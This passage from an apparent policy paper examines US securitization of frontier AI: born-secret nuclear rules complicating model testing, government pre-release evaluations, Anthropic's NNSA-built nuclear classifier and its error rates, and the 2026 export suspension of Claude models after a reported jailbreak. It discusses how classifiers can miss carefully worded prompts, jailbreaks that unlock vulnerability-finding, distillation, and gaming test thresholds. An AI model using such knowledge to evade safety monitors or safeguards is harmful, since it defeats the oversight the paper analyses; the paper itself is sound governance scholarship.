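American officials usually make information secret by deciding to classify it, but nuclear weapons information needs no such decision. In 1946 Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which now covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains that such information is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without government help. Officials can only decide to release it. Quist says no other kind of information has this status.

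Officials have rarely applied the rule to private work. The Federation of American Scientists once reported what it thought was the only case, then corrected itself after two former heads of the Energy Department's classification office recalled others. One involved separating isotopes with lasers, and another laser fusion research at a private company in the early 1970s.

Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how the government used the law in 1979 to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had written it using interviews with scientists and public information. Government lawyers argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and a judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case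 months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, and the article came out. Zhang and Henderson think courts could treat a chatbot's answer as the judge treated Morland's article, since a language model also combines scattered public facts.

An AI company therefore can't easily check its own model's answers about weapon design, because staff without security clearances can't look up the correct ones. If the company hires a physicist to write an accurate answer key, the key may itself be Restricted Data. Sharing it is a crime only if the person sharing it intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the information will be used that way, which should protect well-meaning testers. But Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in 1979 more or less inferred the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the information. A company that has publicly warned about nuclear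 risks from AI would find it especially hard to plead ignorance, so a cautious company needs the government's help.

The legal risk is greatest for open models, which anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter the answers. If users can extract nuclear secrets from a downloadable model, Zhang and Henderson suggest, the model file might be Restricted Data. They also think the federal law might override state rules on nuclear information. That could have limited a 2024 California bill, later vetoed, which would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms. No court has ruled on how this old statute applies to an AI model, so these interpretations are untested.

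Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. A virologist's discovery in a private laboratory isn't automatically classified, and most of the relevant science is in journals. Companies and their consultants can therefore write and grade biological tests themselves, as Casagrande's firm did in 2023. They may still keep the questions private, because a well-chosen set of hard laboratory questions with correct answers could save a weapons maker months of reading. But they can decide for themselves how much to publish, while the law restricts what nuclear testers can publish.

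### How a government test works

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these let the government evaluate models before and after release, and officials had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

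The developer then gives the testers access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. If the model refuses a question about nerve agents, the testers learn that its safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could answer without them. However, a test without safeguards overstates what an ordinary customer can get from the product, so testers need to try both versions to judge how dangerous a release would be.

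Some of the evaluators come from an interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its first members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* in November 2024, included the Defense Department and its NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They cover nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological dangers, as well as cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Pooling experts makes sense because an agency that knows about pathogens may know nothing about bomb design.

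Evaluators give the model questions or tasks and judge the results. When the answers involve nuclear secrets, the evaluators need security clearances and computers approved for classified material. Running the model on those computers is much easier than sending the secrets to its developer. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic and the NNSA had spent over a year looking for safe ways to deploy the company's Claude models in top secret environments.

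The testers report their findings to the developer privately. If the findings contain secrets, the testers have to write a version that engineers without clearances may read. An engineer might then learn that the model gives dangerous answers on some broad subject without learning which answers or why. The developer decides how to respond, for example by training the model to refuse, adding a filter or delaying the release. Under a voluntary agreement, it could also do nothing.

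CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. The number indicates that testing has become routine, but it is little evidence of the tests' quality. NIST's announcement doesn't break the total down by subject or include how many evaluations found a serious problem or led a company to change its model.

UK AISI also depends on developers for early access. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, including some of their methods and scores. These reports are evidence that government testers can examine unreleased models for biological and cyber capabilities and still publish some of their findings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam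 Altman, as saying that working closely with the institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere will matter more as models improve.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's work with the NNSA is the best-documented example of a company acting on secret test results. According to Anthropic, the partnership began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear answers from Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be about weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. NNSA officials wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read.

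Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. They couldn't test it on real material, because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its customers' privacy. Instead, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some harmless. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

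In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones.

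A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of achieving it. Real users also ask far more harmless questions than harmful ones. If ten of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous, a 2 percent error rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms, and staff would have to find the ten dangerous conversations among them.

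Anthropic ran into false alarms when it tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers were deliberately using alarming prompts, and a careful spy would presumably use more innocent wording.

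Anthropic published the classifier's error rates, its method and an example of failure, so outsiders can assess the classifier to a limited extent. But only someone with a clearance could check the NNSA's list for gaps. If the list omits an important sign of weapons work, prompts based on it could omit the same sign, and the classifier might score well while missing real cases.

### The June order and the missing framework

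Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a separate and more secretive process for cyber capabilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could offer their models for review.

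Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. The government gets access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners, and the public launch may come later still. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the early release is meant to let operators of banks, utilities and other critical systems prepare their defences.

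Trump's order requires only the measurement process to be classified. It also calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure rules to protect the developers' models, but it doesn't require the government to keep the framework secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the agencies had met their August 1 deadline. The White House then declined to publish the result. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

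Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September groups on the left and the right were asking for the framework's release. Developers of open models had largely not received a preview. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also wrote to the White House, and its Tim Harper told CBS that "the public has a right to know" how the government interprets the law. On September 10 CBS found no indication of when the White House might publish the framework. It was apparently still unpublished in early December.

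CAISI's own reports also stopped. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a June Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's order. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The center had still not resumed them when the Associated Press reported on it in November, three months after the framework was completed.

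These two decisions are better evidence of securitization than the nuclear tests are. NNSA officials who keep bomb designs secret are following a law that Congress passed decades before chatbots existed. CAISI, by contrast, had been publishing, and NIST normally publishes its voluntary frameworks, including one on managing AI risks in 2023. Secrecy where officials would normally publish is one of the signs that a government has left ordinary procedure. However, the order's voluntary terms are evidence against securitization, since no company has to submit anything. The weapons frame also contributed little directly to the change, because the new secret tests measure hacking.

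### What outsiders cannot check

Critics of this secrecy can object that nobody outside the process can repeat the tests. Results depend on how the testers word their questions, which tools they let the model use and how many attempts they allow, so a model may fail because it lacks a skill or because the testers asked badly. Researchers would normally rerun the test to find out which, but here they have neither the questions nor the version of the model with its safeguards removed. This is a serious limitation, though part of it would remain even if officials published every question, because companies rarely give outsiders such versions.

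Outsiders also can't dispute a threshold they have never seen. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model through without review, and one set too low would waste scarce experts' time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director has a leading role in both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, with no outside check. Other agencies must be consulted, but their officials may have little influence if the director disagrees.

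Finally, the public may not know whether a company took part. CBS reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose their participation. People know that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Altman chose to mention it, calling the process "productive". He didn't have to say what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything. If a company skipped the review and said nothing, the public couldn't tell its model from one that had passed.

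If all this is right, the public has to trust the government's assurances, and that trust might be misplaced for ordinary reasons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff, and raises the question of what would happen if the government had not finished a review within 30 days. Since the process is voluntary, a developer could apparently release the model anyway, although it might fear legal or financial retaliation. Outsiders might not learn that the review was incomplete.

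The conclusion is somewhat too strong, because people can still challenge secret work. TRAINS brings in several agencies with different expertise, and developers can object to findings they think are wrong. But developers have much less reason to object when a test wrongly clears their model. Members of Congress could press officials in classified briefings, though that is hard to do well without independent experts to suggest questions. The critics are right that the current arrangement leaves too few people with both the knowledge and the motive to find mistakes in a favourable result.

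Secrecy may also make well-founded warnings less believable. If officials said that a model could help terrorists and asked for special powers to stop its release, sceptics would reasonably want to see the evidence. Senators already had to rely heavily on Amodei's word in 2023. A record of published findings that later proved accurate would make the next warning more believable, especially to people who suspect the agencies of wanting more power or the companies of wanting publicity.

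### What needs to stay secret

The case for withholding dangerous detail is still strong. A good test question about a weapon identifies a problem that its maker would have to solve, and a good answer key gives the solution. Even the scores could help, since an attacker could use a table of results by subject to choose a model for each step. The same CBS report says Anthropic had shut down multiple potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Outsiders can't easily verify the company's account, but it is a reason not to assume that only harmless amateurs would read the results.

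Testers in any field also need to keep some questions secret so the test stays useful. If questions appear online, developers may include them in training data by accident, and the next model will recall answers it couldn't have worked out. A published cyber threshold could tempt a company to tune a model to score just below it. Because access is voluntary, a company may hand over an unreleased model that lacks safeguards only if the testers promise discretion. A tester that published every weakness immediately would probably get access to fewer models, and would also help hackers.

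These arguments justify hiding questions, answers, detailed scores and unfixed weaknesses, but not the names of participating companies, the stages of the review or the rights of a developer who disagrees. None of that would help anyone make a weapon. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) also makes a security argument for openness. Ted Budd, a Republican, told the White House that CAISI's published findings on flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked for publication "to the extent possible" and supported the NSA's role.

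### Partial remedies

| Remedy | What outsiders could check | What they still couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework and the names of participants | Who took part and what the government asks of them | Whether the tests are any good |
| Publish summaries of results | The main finding and how it compares with earlier models | Whether the evidence supports the finding |
| Publish methods but keep questions secret | How testers chose, ran and graded the questions | Whether particular questions and answers are right |
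| Admit outside reviewers with clearances | Whether people who saw everything agree with the result | The reviewers' detailed reasons |
| Use software that runs tests on hidden data | Whether the reported scores are correct | Whether the questions measure a real danger |

Publishing the framework should come first, because it is already unclassified. Publication would also help developers without government contacts. Zhang and Henderson observe that private conversations with officials might work for a handful of big laboratories, but smaller companies need a clear process once their models approach dangerous capabilities. The White House could remove any sensitive passages and still explain how to request a review.

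Summaries are almost as easy, and the British and American institutes have already produced them. A useful one would give the date and type of test, state whether the safeguards were on, and compare the model with an earlier one or with people using ordinary search tools. Officials could delay publication until the developer had fixed any serious flaw. But whoever writes the summary can choose what to leave out. A sentence such as "testers found no significant concern" would be nearly useless unless the summary also explained what they would have considered significant.

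A recent chemistry test has public methods but secret questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISI after the center's latest name change. Its 600 questions cover subjects where the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. Experts selected them, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67 percent correctly.

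Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but it has published the overall results. It also found that models often answered a question even after recognising that the knowledge could be misused. Other researchers can try to partly replicate this finding with their own questions. But accuracy on chemistry questions doesn't show that a novice could make anything in a laboratory, and outsiders can't judge how close the hidden questions come to real weapons work.

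For nuclear tests, outside reviewers with clearances are the best option, since no public version can show whether the answer key is right. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement for the NSA's cyber tests, in which the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and AI expertise, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

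The proposal would make reviewers more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centres, so a reviewer might hesitate to tell an important customer that its test was poor. Congress could reduce the problem by choosing some of the reviewers and letting them publish a short unclassified opinion, including dissents. An extra review would also take up part of the 30-day window, so reviewers should probably examine the test in advance instead of rechecking every model.

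Software could help with the narrower problem of verifying scores. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. In principle, such tools could let a university confirm that a score was calculated correctly without seeing the questions or the model. The university would still be unable to judge whether the questions were sensible.

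Even nuclear secrets can be declassified. The statute, as published by GovInfo, requires continuous review of Restricted Data to find information that officials can release without undue risk to national security. The Defense Department must take part in the decision when the information mainly concerns the military use of atomic weapons. Officials could use this process to declassify an old test question that no longer matters, or to approve a careful description of how testers judge whether a model has helped.

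The companies' own auditors are unlikely to fill the gap. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that, under the White House accord of September 29, the six signatories are to monitor their models for dangers including cyber, biological and chemical threats. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in early December that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and aimed to have board committees review compliance by the end of January. A company can choose not to rehire its auditor, and none of the milestones Reuters lists includes publishing the auditor's findings.

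## Emergency powers over AI models and developers

Officials use emergency logic when they appeal to survival to shorten deliberation, widen their own discretion or set aside ordinary procedure. A president who shuts down a model without hearing from its developer has shortened deliberation. If the president may do this just because a model seems dangerous, he or she has very wide discretion. An agency that skips a legally required consultation has set aside procedure.

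A rule can be very strict without being an emergency measure. Senator Cantwell's plan to keep covered models off the market until they pass an independent audit could cost developers more than a two-week suspension would. But Congress would debate the plan first, companies could read it in advance, and it would apply to all of them. The FRONTIER Act is a mixed case because Congress would debate the commerce secretary's emergency power once, in the normal way, but the secretary could later use it quickly.

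### The June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it to far fewer customers. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

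Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, though Lutnick hadn't told it to cut off Americans.

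Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence if military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might otherwise obtain a product. This notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, takes effect without public consultation. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025, but Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case of the government using export controls on a particular frontier model.

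Lutnick said the danger was that foreign military intelligence could obtain the models, but he didn't explain what it would do with them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the real concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws for attackers.

Lutnick based the suspension on the military-intelligence rule, not on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Before his letter became public, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* initially linked the suspension to those weapons, because Commerce has often used is-informed letters when an export might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The closest anyone came to invoking weapons of mass destruction was when David Sacks, the former White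 House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's and Anthropic's accounts of events. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated the jailbreak, and Anthropic then refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Their support is some evidence in Anthropic's favor because they know how defenders use such tools, but many of them may not have seen the jailbreak.

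Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such evaluations. Since CAISI had paused its public reports, outsiders have little basis to judge which of the two accounts is right. Kessler also said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send an is-informed letter.

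The suspension fits two parts of the definition well. Commerce acted within days of the release, without consulting the other departments, and Lutnick set no standard that Anthropic could meet to end the controls. The claim that survival was at stake was much weaker, since Lutnick described a risk of diversion and did not mention mass deaths.

### Appeals, legal doubts and the end of the controls

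Lutnick set out how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the Straits Times' account mentions no right of appeal. The Next Web (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion is an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada.

The main legal question was whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chatbot conversation qualifies, because the user sees only the replies and not the model's weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau also advised companies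 in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally wasn't an export.

Commerce's best answer is that a foreign laboratory might gain much of a model's ability through distillation, without stealing the file. The laboratory would send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible for another reason, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. But neither argument explains why a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries should stop a paralegal in Toronto from using Fable 5.

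In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 remained blocked. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, after more talks with the company and 18 days after the restrictions began.

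### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Trump administration had already used security powers against Anthropic in February, in a dispute over what the military could do with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) documents the facts unusually well. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it didn't think Claude was safe for either.

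On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to make it provide Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential.

On February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and said that the company was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk". About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. Trump objected that the company wanted a say in how the military used its product, and nobody in the dispute argued that Claude might help a terrorist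 make a weapon.

Congress wrote the supply chain law in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by adversaries. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, and notify Congress. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record doesn't show that the Pentagon considered any. Government lawyers conceded that he had no authority to impose the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

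Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated three days after the announcements. He feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model once the military has installed it. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating, writing "we are very close here".

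Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, denied the company a fair process and broken the supply chain law. An emergency could have justified acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond, but the government hadn't shown that one existed. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

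The Pentagon's use of emergency logic is much harder to defend than Commerce's, because the Pentagon could have let the contract go, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. A jailbroken hacking model is at least the kind of danger that might need a fast response. But the February dispute made the June order look worse, because Hegseth greeted the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. His remark doesn't prove that Lutnick had the same motive, though a published explanation in June would have done a lot to rule that out.

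### Safeguards and the abuses they prevent

Amodei has himself asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Two days before Lutnick's letter, he called for mandatory outside testing and for protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Experience in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's approval before a shutdown | Acting on weak evidence or a grudge | Commerce needed nobody's approval in June |
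| An expiry date | Letting a temporary measure drag on | The June controls ran "until further notice" |
| A list of named risks | Using a safety power to win some other dispute | Hegseth used a law against sabotage in a quarrel over contract terms |
| Published reasons | Hiding the motive, or treating similar companies differently | Lutnick never explained why he chose these two models |
| Notice and a chance to reply | Acting on a mistake | Anthropic could have corrected Michael's belief that it controlled installed models |

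The proposals in Congress differ mainly on when a judge gets involved. The bill that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune negotiated would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court afterwards. That wouldn't have helped much in June, when the controls ended a week after Legion sued. A draft bill from Anthropic would require a judge's order first. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the judge could halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

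If a model is already helping an attacker, waiting for a judge gives the attacker more time. A reasonable compromise would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for a few days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill sets a time limit only on the NSA's review before release.

A list of named risks can be too narrow or too vague. The reported version of Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, but not chemical or nuclear weapons. A judge might therefore be unable to stop a model that was helping someone make sarin. A longer list would fix this, but a vague category such as "threats to national security" would let officials bring almost any dispute back within its scope.

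The government can publish its reasons without helping attackers if it names only the type of danger at first. Companies with similar models would then know to check for the same problem.

Officials can ignore safeguards, as Hegseth did with those in the supply chain law, or get around even good ones by using a different power. If Congress required a judge's order for shutdowns but left export law unchanged, a commerce secretary could send another is-informed letter. Anthropic's draft sensibly addresses this by barring every other agency from suspending a model, but that would also prevent the NSA from acting if Commerce was slow.

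### Partial securitization or ordinary law?

The 1998 theory suggests that officials gain room to break normal rules when an audience accepts a claim about survival. Yet most American measures on frontier AI have been voluntary or relied on existing law. Critics can call this partial securitization. On their reading, Trump's June 2 order offered developers a voluntary review, and ten days later Commerce showed what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Mayer Brown reports that another developer initially gave its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the United States now had, in practice, an AI licensing regime.

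*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) is less accusatory but also warns that each one-off decision becomes a precedent, and that these precedents can add up to a system of rules nobody debated.

Defenders of the government can read the same events as proof that officials can act on alarm without suspending normal rules. Lutnick relied on a statute Congress had passed and a type of letter BIS already used. He narrowed the controls after two weeks and removed them four days later. A customer could sue, and members of both parties questioned Kessler in public. In the Pentagon case, a judge overruled the defence secretary. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis allows that the June controls may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, even if they were disproportionate.

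The critics are more persuasive about the June order itself. A measure can be exceptional even when it rests on an old statute, and Commerce stretched this one to cover something its own bureau had said for years was not an export. Cooperation is also less voluntary when refusing could bring a private letter that shuts down a product overnight.

On weapons of mass destruction, though, the defenders have the better case. Warnings about AI-assisted pandemics and nerve agents contain the strongest claims about survival, but they have led mainly to voluntary tests and reporting duties. The two harshest measures of 2026 instead followed a jailbreak and a contract dispute. This fits poorly with the theory, which predicts the most drastic action where the alleged threat is greatest. One likely reason is that both measures targeted a single company, so officials could act without imposing rules on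 an industry that Trump wanted to protect.

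## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds a reliable way to stop its models from helping users design viruses. An American official who thinks AI threatens humanity would see China as a partner in restraint, want every developer to have the method, and willingly share American methods in return. An official who thinks AI threatens the United States might also want the method, but would worry about what Chinese engineers could learn from the exchange. This official wants both to contain the danger of AI and to gain an advantage from it, and these aims often conflict.

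The two officials disagree about the referent object, the thing that needs protection, so they could read the same evidence on uplift and still recommend opposite policies.

### Securitization above the level of the state

Most research on securitization concerns states and nations, which can easily present each other as threats. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, used the term macrosecuritization for cases in which the referent object, the thing to be protected, is larger than a state, such as the West, a religion or all of humanity. An audience is harder to find in these cases because humanity, for example, has no electorate or legislature to which a leader can appeal, as a president can within a country. In macrosecuritization, one overarching threat gives many smaller security issues a common meaning. During the Cold War, for example, American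 officials treated a civil war in Angola and an election in Italy as parts of the same struggle.

The Cold War example also shows that a referent object can be larger than a state and still exclude half the world. Defending "the free world" gave American and West German leaders a common cause, but it gave Soviet leaders no reason to hold back, because a rival has a reason for restraint only if the referent object includes that rival.

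### Why great powers usually fail to agree

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract of his dissertation, which compares the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. In each case, Sears looked at the competition between people who wanted to protect humanity and people who wanted to protect their own nation. He explained the outcome by how stable the balance of power was, how much influence each camp had over its government, and what political leaders believed about the threats.

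Sears concluded that the great powers determine whether macrosecuritization succeeds, because no world government can act for humanity. It can succeed if they agree on the danger, but it fails when they fear each other more than they fear the shared threat.

The atomic case supports him well. When Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, he told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". But the plan let the United States keep its bombs until international controls were working, while Soviet negotiators wanted the weapons banned first. The American sequence would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while its rival still had some, and the Soviet one would have ended the American monopoly before anyone could check for cheating. In August, while the talks continued, President Truman signed the law that made information about nuclear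 weapons secret from the moment it came into existence.

The Biological Weapons Convention was more successful. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and cheap biological ones would mainly have helped countries that couldn't afford a nuclear arsenal. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

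Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw a more hopeful lesson from this history. They argue that national securitization can be a first step towards macrosecuritization, because states dismantled their biological weapons for national security reasons and only later negotiated a treaty. The history was less orderly, since Britain proposed a treaty before Nixon decided to give up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union never dismantled its programme. But they are right that national interest played a large part. Nixon could support a ban because he didn't think he needed the weapons he was giving up.

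Three cases are not many, and one was still unfinished when Sears wrote. The reasoning may also be circular, because a researcher may infer from leaders' failure to cooperate that they cared most about national power. Uchaev (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, agrees that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has failed, but finds the existing explanations unconvincing. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues instead that nuclear powers don't disarm because states want a stable sense of identity. If French leaders keep nuclear weapons partly because they think a great power should have them, a friendlier Russia would not be enough to persuade them to disarm.

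In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) fear that powerful states claiming to protect humanity will pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". The Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan roughly this way. A modern equivalent might be a rule that only today's leading AI companies may train frontier models. Someone could defend the rule as necessary for human survival, but it would also preserve the American lead. Their objection means that a proposal for restraint needs to bind its sponsor too, though it doesn't make shared dangers less real.

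### Restraint or a race

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and Western countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the group's statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, issued in 2023 and 2024. The scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and called for joint research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this risk-based macrosecuritization because the scientists wanted lasting precautions rather than emergency powers. The Beijing statement also listed red lines that no AI system should cross, including substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

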